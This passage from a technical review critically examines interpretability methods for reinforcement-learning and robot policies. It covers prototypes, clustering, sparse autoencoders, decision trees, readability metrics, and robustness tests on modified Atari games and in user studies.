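Vamshi and Yang ran a study with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the automatically selected prototypes for Car Racing. The other was told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 situations. Ten situations came from the normal game, where the car drove well. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed.

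Both groups gave similar ratings in the normal situations. In the modified ones, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the prototype group's ratings were closer to what happened.

This is encouraging, but the prototypes may have helped simply by showing people what a familiar road looks like, because every familiar situation in the study was safe and every unfamiliar one was dangerous. A few random frames from the normal game might have had the same effect. A third group shown random frames would have tested this.

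The participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They gave similar ratings to the automatic and hand-picked examples of accelerating, and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. The choice of examples may therefore affect readers more than it affects the agent's score.

### What the similarity measures

Two situations can have a high similarity score and still look different to a person. *PIP Net* (2023) calls this mismatch a "semantic gap" and describes it in image classifiers that use prototypes to recognise birds and cars. The paper suggests the main cause is that these models encourage interpretability only at the level of whole classes.

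PW-Net's similarities are even less likely to match human judgement, because its projection networks learn only from the original agent's actions. If the similarity to the right-turn example is zero, steering at −1 requires a similarity of 1 to the left-turn example, which means a d² of about 0.58. Steering at −0.5 requires a d² of about 1.54. Training sets these distances to reproduce the original agent's steering, regardless of whether the current road looks like the one in the example. "This resembles the left-turn example" could therefore mean little more than "the original agent would turn left here".

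This problem cannot be detected from game scores. In Acrobot and HumanoidStandup, examples chosen by a simple rule worked about as well as carefully selected ones, probably because the projections can adapt to either. The participants' ratings don't show whether the problem exists either, because they measure how well a picture represents an action, not whether the agent's current situation resembles the picture.

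Ragodos and colleagues reply that matching situations that look different can be useful. If ProtoX matches a pipe to a hole, the reader learns that the agent jumps over both. They accept that people may distrust an explanation if the matched frames look entirely different, so ProtoX learns visual similarity first and then allows only limited changes to it. PW-Net has no such restriction.

Even when a match looks right, it doesn't show which features the match was based on. Ragodos and colleagues interpret one Seaquest prototype for moving up as a situation in which the submarine has rescued divers and can safely surface because no enemies are ahead. To check what the prototype represents, they overlaid the 60 most similar frames. The submarine was in about the same place in all of them, but its oxygen level and the number of divers varied. The match therefore seems to depend mainly on position,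 though a reader who saw only the prototype could easily have believed the explanation about divers.

Prototype images can leave out relevant facts. The Seaquest agent had learned to fire at enemies before they entered the screen, so some prototypes show a submarine firing with no enemy in view.

Covering small patches of the prototype and measuring how much the similarity changes can show which aspect is relevant. Ragodos and colleagues tried this with a Mario agent that they had deliberately trained badly, so that it never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision with a frame from the start of the level, where the path was clear, and only the sky affected the similarity. With a good agent, the important area was around Mario.

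The test shows what ProtoX's similarity depended on, which may differ from what the bad agent used, because ProtoX had access only to recordings of the agent's play. The researchers concluded that the agent failed because it looked only at the sky. But if the agent did much the same thing everywhere, ProtoX could predict its actions from almost any part of the frame, including the sky.

The same test would be more informative with PW-Net, where similarity determines the action. In Pong, the current frame and the prototype for "up" might both show the ball and the opponent's paddle near the top. Someone could move only the opponent's paddle in the current frame and compute the similarity again. If the similarity dropped sharply, the agent would be using the shortcut that SCoBots revealed, even though the original match looked sensible.

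The distinction also matters outside games. MIT News describes a test of the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a related method that explains a self-driving car's decisions with named concepts instead of examples. The car regularly stopped near cyclists, and its safety driver assumed it had detected them. CW-Net's explanations showed that the planning model had not recognised the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency brake took over. A picture of an earlier stop beside a cyclist would probably have reinforced the driver's mistaken belief.

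## Clusters and sparse features in an agent's embedding

A prototype shows a person a picture to compare with the current situation, but doesn't name what the two have in common. Several recent methods look for categories that the agent has already formed. They search its embedding for recurring patterns without using labels, and a person then interprets each pattern.

### Choosing moves from 64 clusters

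*Prism* does this by clustering. It starts with an agent that can already play Go on a small board of 7 by 7 points, freezes the agent's encoder and records the embeddings of many positions, each a vector of 128 numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into 64 clusters, which the paper calls concepts. A new policy then learns to play with only the cluster number as its input:

```
embedding = encoder(board)
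concept   = number of the nearest cluster centre
move      = policy(concept)
```

The policy cannot distinguish two positions in the same cluster, apart from which moves are legal. A person could therefore write out the whole policy as a table with 64 rows, each ranking the 50 possible moves. This restriction had little effect on how well the agent played. Trained with PPO, it won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, with the clusters and 98.5% without them. However, the encoder receives the positions of the stones directly, so the agent does not have to find them in an image.

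To test whether the concepts determine the moves, the researcher took 500 positions and replaced each one's cluster number with five others in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 replacements. The policy has no other input that could cause its decisions, so this figure mainly measures how much the rows of the table differ, though the paper presents it as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's decisions.

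In a second, more informative test, the agent played a random legal move whenever a particular cluster came up. Before this change, it had won every game.

| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves in this cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Cluster 16 matters far more than cluster 47, although it occurs half as often. The paper exaggerates the effect by describing a 51.8% win rate as close to that of a random agent, which wins only 3.5% of games. It also reports that the win rate rose for three clusters, which is impossible if it was already 100%.

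Neither test shows what cluster 16 means. Someone would have to study its positions to find out, and the researcher leaves verbal descriptions to future work. A name given to the cluster might not fit after another run, because when the researcher reran k-means on the same embeddings with different random starting points, the clusters overlapped only partly. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A more lenient measure gave 0.59, which the researcher interprets as a sign of a stable underlying structure.

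Clusters that captured something general about Go might be useful to other agents. *Prism* tests this by pairing the clusters of two agents so that the centres in each pair are as similar as possible overall. One agent's encoder then identifies the cluster, and the other agent's policy chooses the move for the paired cluster, with no further training. Two of the six combinations of three agents won clearly more than half their games (69.5% and 76.4%). Without the pairing step, the first of these won 9.2%.

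These win rates are poor evidence that the clusters describe strategy, because GnuGo has a weakness on such a small board. A cruder pairing method matched all 64 clusters to the same partner, and the resulting policy won 97.2% of its games even though it ignored the board completely. The encoder of one of the three agents put every position into a single cluster during play, and that agent still won 98% of its games with its own policy.

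The same procedure failed in Breakout. An agent that had earned 15.1 points per life earned 0.3 when it had to act through clusters, no more than a random agent. The paper attributes the failure to k-means, which groups similar frames together even when the ball's movement calls for opposite actions. Unlike the selection method of Raman and colleagues, k-means does not use action values, so it can merge states that require different actions.

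### Several features at once

Clustering gives each situation a single label, while a sparse autoencoder can describe a situation with several features at once, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" and "the arm is moving down".

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain why researchers don't simply read the embedding's own coordinates. A network represents far more quantities than an embedding has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. This is known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder learns a larger set of directions, called features, and rewrites each embedding x as a sum of a few of them:

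```
activity        a = ReLU(W x + b)      (negative values become 0)
reconstruction  y = c + sum of a[i] * u[i]
loss              = |x - y|^2 + lambda * sum of a[i]
```

Here u[i] is a unit vector in the direction of feature i, and a[i] is how active the feature is. The first part of the loss preserves the information in the embedding. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero.

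Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the embedding (1.2, 1.6) exactly by giving the first two features activities of 1.2 and 1.6, or by giving the third an activity of 2. The total activity is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favours the third feature. If this embedding occurs whenever a ball is approaching, a person can name the third feature "ball approaching", although neither coordinate has that meaning by itself.

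Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on an agent for the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to clear nine objects from a board by putting each one into the correct bucket. One of two rules applies, but the agent isn't told which:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
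| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules differ for every shape, so a single rejected move can be enough to identify the correct rule. The trained agent usually guesses one rule and switches to the other after a rejection. Its input is a symbolic list of the objects' positions, shapes, colours and sizes, along with the results of up to eight earlier moves. The autoencoder is therefore needed only to explain how the agent uses this input.

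The researchers froze the agent, recorded its embeddings at each decision and trained the autoencoder on them. They added a term to the loss to make the features more predictive of the agent's action scores. They then compared the features with eight human concepts, one for each shape or bucket the agent could choose. A feature's precision for a concept is the share of its activations for which the concept is true. For each concept, they grouped the features with a precision of at least 80%.

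| Concepts | Cases in which the group was active | Precision of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 79% | 72% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51% |

A group can be less precise than its members because the members tend to activate correctly on the same decisions and incorrectly on different ones. The group for a bucket was active in roughly twice as many decisions as it should have been. The 100% in the middle column is also less impressive than it looks, because these concepts describe the agent's own choice and training had rewarded the features for predicting that choice.

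One of the more interesting features is active at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, which fits an agent that is trying out rule 2. A designer listing properties of the board would probably not have included "testing a guess". However, the description comes from the 64 decisions in which the feature was most active, and weaker activations may have a different meaning. Matching features to recorded decisions, as Tan and colleagues did, also does not show that changing a feature would change the move.

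### Concepts from a partial view

The players in these board games can see the whole board. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, look for concepts in teams whose members each see only their surroundings. Many of their tests are battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where every agent controls one unit. Their method, ELV, works as follows:

1. Each agent keeps a memory vector that summarises what it has observed and done.
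2. A network turns this memory into 16 concepts, each a vector of 16 numbers.
3. Another network combines the concepts of all the agents into a shared context of 32 numbers.
4. Each concept receives one weight for its relevance to the context and another for how it interacts with the other agents' concepts.
5. The agent computes its action values from the weighted sum of its concepts.

For each concept in step 2, the network produces one vector that represents its presence, another that represents its absence, and a probability p:

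```
concept = p * present + (1 - p) * absent
```

The context in step 3 is meant to make up for what each agent cannot see. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the full state of the game from the context, which is possible only if the agents' concepts contain enough information about it. The full state is privileged information that is needed only during training.

A second decoder reconstructs each agent's own observation from its concepts. Without it, the concepts could become arbitrary codes that help predict reward but don't correspond to anything the agent observed. Another network predicts an agent's next concepts from its current ones and its action, which encourages the concepts to track changes in the situation. This prediction objective alone could produce concepts that never change, since those are the easiest to predict. The observation decoder discourages this because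 constant concepts can't be used to reconstruct changing observations.

The prediction error also serves as an extra reward, so agents look for situations they cannot yet predict. In a battle of eight units against nine, the full method won over 90% of its games, while a version without the extra reward got stuck with a poor strategy. Removing the observation decoder hurt performance most in a battle of six units against eight. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the variety of unit types, but each side in that battle has only one type.

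ELV matched existing methods in easy battles and beat them in the hardest ones. In a food-gathering game on a 10-by-10 grid, ELV earned similar rewards whether agents could see two, four or eight squares away. MA²E, a 2025 method for the same problem, did much worse at the two shorter ranges.

This suggests that the shared context helps when the view is limited, but the comparison may not be fair. The context depends on the whole team's concepts, so agents need access to each other's concepts during play. The paper describes the agents as acting on local observations and doesn't explain how they would exchange concepts. If ELV's agents can in effect communicate and the other methods' agents can't, a short range of vision would hurt ELV's agents less.

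### Readable rules over unnamed features

A program can fit a decision tree to an embedding without knowing what any coordinate means. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) does this for two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The original SILVER (2025) worked only for tasks with named variables and two possible actions. The new version compresses four game frames into 16 numbers and uses Shapley values to measure how much each number contributes to the agent's decision.

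A feature's Shapley value is the average change in an output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose an action's score is 0 without features A and B, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6. B adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 4. A policy cannot run with a feature missing, so the method averages the policy's output over states that have the same values for the features that are present.

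In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, k-means sorts the states into nine groups according to their Shapley values. For each of the 36 pairs of groups, the method picks a state about equally far from both centres. The original version inferred the right action from these distances, which becomes ambiguous when a state lies near several groups. Qian and Zhao instead ask the trained agent what it would do, which is the "RL-guided labelling" of the title. They then fit a decision tree to the labelled states. One path through the tree for a PPO agent looks like this:

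```
feature 12 <= 14173.283 ?   yes
feature 4  <= 2304.729 ?    yes
feature 2  <= 6694.608 ?    yes: action 7
```

A reader can follow these tests but can't tell from them whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing from a ghost. The researchers acknowledge that their features "lack explicit semantic meanings" and hope to derive meaningful ones with a vision-language model.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) simplifies the method by training the tree on every state from 1,000 games instead of on selected boundary states, so it uses Shapley values only to explain the features' influence. The trees scored about as well as the PPO and DQN agents they imitated. In Road Runner, they reached 103% of the original score for PPO and 99% for DQN, a learning method based on action values. A third learning method produced an agent that took the same action throughout both games, so the tree's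 perfect imitation of it was meaningless.

In the new tree for Ms. Pac-Man and PPO, the first test compares feature 13 with 0.81. Each training run creates its own features, so a name someone worked out for a feature in one agent would not apply to the next agent. In Lunar Lander, the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle, and Qian and colleagues point out that people can read the resulting equations directly in those terms. The fitting procedure is the same in both games, so the difference in readability comes from the named inputs.

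Both research teams ran a user study, one with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning and the other with 50 participants. Each participant saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers measured accuracy and response time, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5.

Both papers conclude that their policies preserve human comprehension and trust, but this task is a weak test of comprehension. A participant can get every answer right by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what feature 12 represents. A better test would ask what the agent would do if someone moved a ghost, because answering that requires knowing how the features relate to the game.

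### Checking names given afterwards

When a programmer writes a feature such as ball.y, its intended meaning is fixed before training. Researchers have to work out what clusters and sparse features represent after the network is trained, and a plausible interpretation may be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for just one layer of one robot policy. Nobody could study all of these by hand, so researchers have begun to automate the naming.

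Sun and colleagues name their concepts after parts of the agent's observation, which already have labels such as "enemy 1" and "teammate 2". They measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part, then assign every part to a different concept. The names therefore come from features that the game's programmers defined. They may also make the concepts look simpler than they are, because each concept gets at most one name even if it encodes several parts.

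In a recorded battle, the concept named "enemy 1" became less active as that enemy moved away, recovered when it came back and dropped sharply when it died, which gives the name some support. To test the concepts' causal effects, the researchers fixed the probability p of one concept at a time at 0 or 1. The agents had won every game before this change, and each result below is based on ten games.

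| Assigned name | Win rate with p = 0 | Win rate with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The agents clearly depend on some of these concepts. But a lower win rate does not confirm that a concept is named correctly, since disabling any important part of the network would have a similar effect. All five enemies in this battle are of the same type, so it is odd that the team cannot win without the concept for enemy 3 but usually wins without the one for enemy 5. The enemy 3 concept may well encode something else too. A better test would be to switch off that concept and check whether the agents stop reacting to enemy 3 in particular.

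Ahmed and colleagues run this more specific kind of test on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mostly from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, but the problem of naming their features is the same. The researchers first fix a list of concepts. Some describe the state, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "the gripper closes next". In simulated tasks, the correct label for every frame comes from the simulator.

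A feature receives a name only if the concept is true in at least 90% of its activations. It must also be active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true and at least 50 times overall. If several concepts qualify, the researchers name the feature after the one it covers best. They then repeat the test on new episodes. To guard against features that respond to a single recording, they require the activations to come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one.

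That danger appeared in an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues cite. People named the features by looking at examples, and the study classed at most one in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA, one of the models in both studies. The rest responded to a narrow set of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method, because the earlier autoencoder averaged all the parts of a frame into one vector, while theirs processes each part separately. For π0.5, another of the models, their autoencoder's features covered between 42 and 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the embedding's own coordinates. When they trained the OpenVLA autoencoder twice from different starting points, 81% to 83% of the named features appeared both times, though not always under the same name.

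Decision concepts get a further test called clamping, which holds the feature's activity at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot moves. If a feature stands for "move left", clamping it should make the arm go left. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence for a name than a drop in performance, because it shows that the arm moves in the direction the feature is named for.

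In π0.5, the same test gave the opposite result. Clamping the feature named for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The researchers maintain that the name is correct because the feature accompanies these movements and controls that axis. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. But only the clamping test revealed that an engineer who strengthened this feature to push the arm in the named direction would push it the other way.

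Clamping a feature above its normal range shows that it can move the arm, but not how much it contributes to ordinary decisions. The researchers also used this test only for decisions. A name such as "the bowl is grasped" doesn't imply any single movement, so the evidence for it is the feature's match with the simulator's labels.

These limits matter when people use the names to explain a failure. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The diagnosis is an early decision if "gripper closes next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not. But the naming rule accepts features that are inactive in up to 95% of the cases where their concept is true, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the policy did not register the concept.

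The named features were good at detecting failures. For π0.5 in simulation, an alarm based on them caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for an alarm based on the full embedding. The features were much less useful for explaining failures. A language model using the record of active concepts identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the researchers blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover enough stages of each task. They plan to add concepts for more stages, and someone will have to define and label those concepts too.

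## Comparing agents with and without symbolic inputs

Many published comparisons cannot show whether named inputs are worth the work of obtaining them for a readable agent. They test a readable policy that receives true coordinates against a neural policy that receives pixels, so the agents differ in both their policies and their inputs. Grandien and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair because only the neural agent has to identify what is on the screen.

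### Separating the input from the policy

A fair test would change either the type of input or the type of policy while keeping everything else the same. The table shows which agents belong to each of the four combinations of input and policy.

| | True objects or concepts | Objects or concepts predicted from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | SCoBots before distillation; PPO and PQN in the NEXUS tests; the true-concept agents used to judge LICORICE | LICORICE; INSIGHT's coordinate agent; end-to-end SCoBots before distillation |
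| Readable policy | NUDGE; SCoBots trees; INTERPRETER | INSIGHT's equations; the gaze-guided logic rules; end-to-end SCoBots rules |

Comparing agents within a column shows how much performance is lost by making the policy readable, and comparing them within a row shows how much is lost to imperfect perception. Most studies cover only one row or column. The original SCoBots and NEXUS papers cover the left column, INSIGHT the right column and LICORICE the top row. Grandien and colleagues cover all four combinations with the same games and relation functions, and add a neural agent that plays from whole frames.

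In the Boxing experiments, the best rules matched the pixel agent when they received true objects but fell far behind it with extracted ones, so the usual comparison can be misleading.

Researchers also cannot work out the score of one combination from the other three. In Boxing, with all the relations and a one-layer network, the neural policy scored 97.0 with true objects and 56.8 with extracted ones, while rules with true objects scored 77.4. If the losses from using extracted objects and from using rules added up, rules with extracted objects would score about 37, but they scored 9.2. In Pong, with the same configuration, the rules scored higher with extracted objects (−3.2) than with true ones (−15.8). Each figure comes from a single agent and five episodes, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the losses clearly don't have to add up.

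The agent that plays from whole frames is a baseline for a different decision, whether to use an object list at all. In Boxing, even the best neural policy with extracted objects scored about 25 points less than this pixel agent. A designer who chose this extractor would lose those points even without making any part of the policy readable.

### Measuring readability without people

These comparisons measure how well agents play, but a designer also needs to know how readable their policies are. User studies are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measurements that a computer can make.

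Decision time and program size are both based on simulatability, the ease with which a person could carry out a model's calculations by hand. The time a computer needs for one decision approximates the effort of working out a single action, and the program's size in bytes approximates the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree can take much more effort to read than to use for a single action, because each decision follows only one path through it.

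Before measuring anything, the researchers "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that performs every operation in sequence, without loops or array operations. One of their unfolded policies is for the hill-climbing task Mountain Car. It computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

```
push left    0.969 * s[0] - 30.830 * s[1] + 0.575
do nothing  -0.205 * s[0] + 22.592 * s[1] - 0.630
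push right  -0.763 * s[0] +  8.237 * s[1] + 0.054
```

Here s[0] is the car's position and s[1] its velocity. If the car is at −0.5 and rolling left at a speed of 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. If it is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the program pushes right. In both cases it pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which makes the swings larger.

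Unfolding was necessary because, without it, policies of the same type received almost the same measurements even when one had many more parameters than another. Kohler and colleagues also criticise the INSIGHT paper for comparing its run time with NUDGE's without putting both into a common form. Run times may differ because one program uses fast array operations while the other runs step by step, which is unrelated to readability.

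### No best type of policy

To see how readability relates to performance, the researchers took trained neural agents from a public collection and distilled them into about 40,000 small policies of four types:

- linear policies, like the one for Mountain Car
- decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees, in which a test can compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold
- small neural networks

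The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robot tasks and four Atari games with object lists from OCAtari. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, so there is much less evidence for those games.

Most of the distillation used DAgger, in which the student policy plays after the first round and the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The student can therefore learn from situations that the teacher doesn't encounter in its own play. Students trained only on the teacher's play did worse in both the control problems and the robot tasks.

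The type of policy that best balanced readability and reward varied by task. It was a small neural network in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, and a tree in Pong. Readability did not always reduce performance. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy simple can help it generalise.

In Seaquest, however, no policy reached the researchers' success threshold of 2,000 points. Seaquest's object list contains 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. The researchers also trained a model to predict the run time and size of good policies from properties of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the total importance for run time and 36% for size. A long list of features therefore makes a policy harder to follow, even if every feature has a name.

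The ranking of policy types also depended on how readability was measured. Judged by run time, trees were more readable than neural networks, but judged by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues say that this agrees with earlier work, because user studies have found trees easier to understand, while Zachary Lipton has argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. But this is weak support for the measurements, since either ranking would have agreed with one of these sources. The user studies also concerned classifiers, in fields such as medicine and protein research, not agents that act over time.

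Better support comes from formal verification, in which software proves that a policy never takes certain actions in certain situations, for example that a lander close to the ground never pushes itself downwards. For neural networks, these proofs took much less time as the policies became smaller and faster. The measurements therefore predict at least one practical benefit, although it helps verification software and not directly a human reader.

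### What program size and run time miss

Neither measurement depends on what the inputs mean. If s[0] and s[1] in the Mountain Car program were coordinates of an embedding, the program would be just as short and fast, but nobody could tell from reading it that it pushes the car in the direction the car is moving. Descriptive names could even make the result slightly worse, because "velocity" takes more bytes than "s[1]".

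The SILVER trees for Ms. Pac-Man, which test unnamed features, could therefore receive a good rating, as could a policy that looks up its move in *Prism*'s table of 64 unnamed clusters.

The measurements also exclude the computation that produces the inputs. In the Atari tests, each program took an object list from OCAtari as input. A complete unfolded program for an agent that plays from pixels would also have to include the object detector or encoder, which would usually be far larger than the policy.

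A designer can unintentionally make a policy measure as more interpretable by choosing its input features. If a programmer supplies the distance between two objects as a feature, a tree that needs this distance becomes shorter and its measurements improve, although the distance must still be calculated outside the tree. The shorter tree helps readers as long as the feature is what its name suggests. But if a neural network computes the feature, the opaque part of the decision has only moved out of the measured program. Researchers could avoid this problem by separately measuring the policy and the software that produces its inputs, and reporting both results.

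### Simplified games

Named inputs might also make agents more robust. A change in the ball's colour cannot mislead a policy that receives only the ball's position. In the preprint *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) tested this by overwriting the console's memory to change Atari games in ways that should make them easier or make no difference. The agents played the changed games without further training.

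The table shows scores in the original and changed games. All four agents learned with PPO. The "shapes" agent receives an image in which every object is a uniform shape, without its colours or name. The "list" agent receives a vector of object data from OCAtari, and SCoBots also receives relations such as distances. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its results, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad games.

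| Game and change | Pixels | Shapes | List | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player is red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
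| River Raid: restricted firing | 16,186 → 933 | 7,958 → 1,677 | 2,175 → 200 | 2,230 → 2,741 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 732 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

The pixel agent's score fell in 14 of the 15 changed games that people also played, usually by more than half. The weakness extends beyond PPO. Five of six learning methods that use pixels went from winning to losing heavily against the lazy opponent in Pong. The sixth, IMPALA, dropped only from 9 to 6.

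The list agent's score fell in ten of the 15 games. New colours did not affect the list agent in Boxing or Breakout, but they also hardly affected the shapes agent, which receives no names. Removing colour from the input is therefore enough to protect an agent from colour changes.

The benefit also depends on where the list of objects comes from. A list read from the game's memory stays the same however the screen looks. A detector that searches for patches of a fixed colour, as OCAtari's vision method does, might miss a ball that had turned red. An agent given the true objects may therefore seem robust partly because the simulator supplies them, which spares the agent the difficult task of detecting them.

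Changes to how a game works were much harder for the list agent. In Pong, it lost almost every point to the lazy opponent and did even worse than the pixel agent, probably because the shortcut described earlier fails when the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball. Naming the paddle's position did not prevent the agent from relying on it.

SCoBots continued to win in Pong, but its developers had earlier trained a version without the opponent in its object list. If they used that version here, its robustness depended on a person's correction as well as on symbolic inputs.

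In Seaquest without enemies, an agent can earn points only by rescuing divers. All four PPO agents scored nothing, whatever their input. In the similar test described earlier, NEXUS scored points but neural agents with the same object lists did not, because NEXUS had rules for rescuing divers.

Delfosse and Blüml conclude that object-based inputs mainly help with visual changes and do not fully eliminate shortcuts. Their tests cover object-based agents trained with PPO, so they do not show whether a tree or program would be more robust. A tree that used the same shortcut would probably lose in the same way, but someone could notice the comparison with the opponent's paddle in the tree and replace it, as Kohler and colleagues did in INTERPRETER.

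The list agent also scored lower than the pixel agent in 12 of the 17 original games, and higher in four. But in OCAtari's earlier tests, agents with object positions did at least as well as pixel agents in all eight games. Some of the agents came from earlier projects, so differences in training may be partly responsible. Weak agents can also seem robust because their scores can't fall much. In Kangaroo, the list agent scored zero both before and after the dangers disappeared.

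### How people coped with the changes

Delfosse and Blüml recruited 160 people to check whether the changes made the games easier. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played the changed version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Bank Heist and a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a different level.

All participants played the changed version second, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Most were also poor players with plenty of room to improve, whereas the pixel agent was already close to the maximum score in Boxing and Pong. Neither point explains why an agent that can cross a busy road fails when the traffic stops, but both weaken the study's evidence about how much people benefit from a simplification, as does having only about ten participants per game.

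Raw scores can also be misleading. In one version of Asterix, people scored 15 times as many points as in the original, and random play scored nine times as many. The list agent's score rose only about sixfold, from 733 to 4,583, so it did worse relative to random play than it had in the original.

### Testing explanations on people

The simplified games show how agents respond to a change, but not whether named features help people predict that response. The most direct test would be to explain the same agent to three groups of people, using named features for one, highlighted image regions for another and example situations for the third. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that make this comparison are hard to find, although some may exist.

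Researchers more often compare one explanation with none. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations of an agent's behaviour and 33 to receive none. They examined whether explanations helped people recognise why an agent had failed, and how they affected satisfaction, trust and mental effort. The prototype study by Vamshi and Yang also had a group without explanations. Qian and colleagues gave all their participants the same decision tree, so their study had no comparison group. Such designs can show that an explanation is better than none, or that people can follow it, but not that it is more useful than another kind.

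A 2020 study included in Saulières's survey comes closer. It compared groups that received saliency maps of objects, reward decomposition (which divides the reward an agent expects into named parts), both, or neither. However, the names describe what the agent expects to gain, not the inputs on which it bases its decision.

The task given to participants also matters. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many studies either involve no people or rely on ratings of confidence and understanding. Such ratings record people's opinions but don't test whether they can use the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend tasks with observable results, such as finding a fault in an agent or working with it. Another possible task is identifying an agent's goal, as in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations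 using Goal Identification* (2025).

The lazy opponent in Pong, which stops moving after each return, would also make a good test. Participants could see an explanation of how an agent plays the normal game, then predict whether it would still win against the lazy opponent. The correct answer is known, and participants could give it reliably only if they understood what the agent depends on.

For a fair comparison, the groups would have to judge the same policy. If one group sees a distilled tree and another sees a saliency map of the original network, they may not be doing so, because the tree and the network may choose different moves. Researchers could avoid this by using the same decision tree as the agent for every group. One group would read the tests that led to a move, another would see the objects in those tests highlighted on the screen, and a third would see earlier frames in which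 the tree followed the same path. Any difference in the groups' predictions would then come from the form of the explanation.
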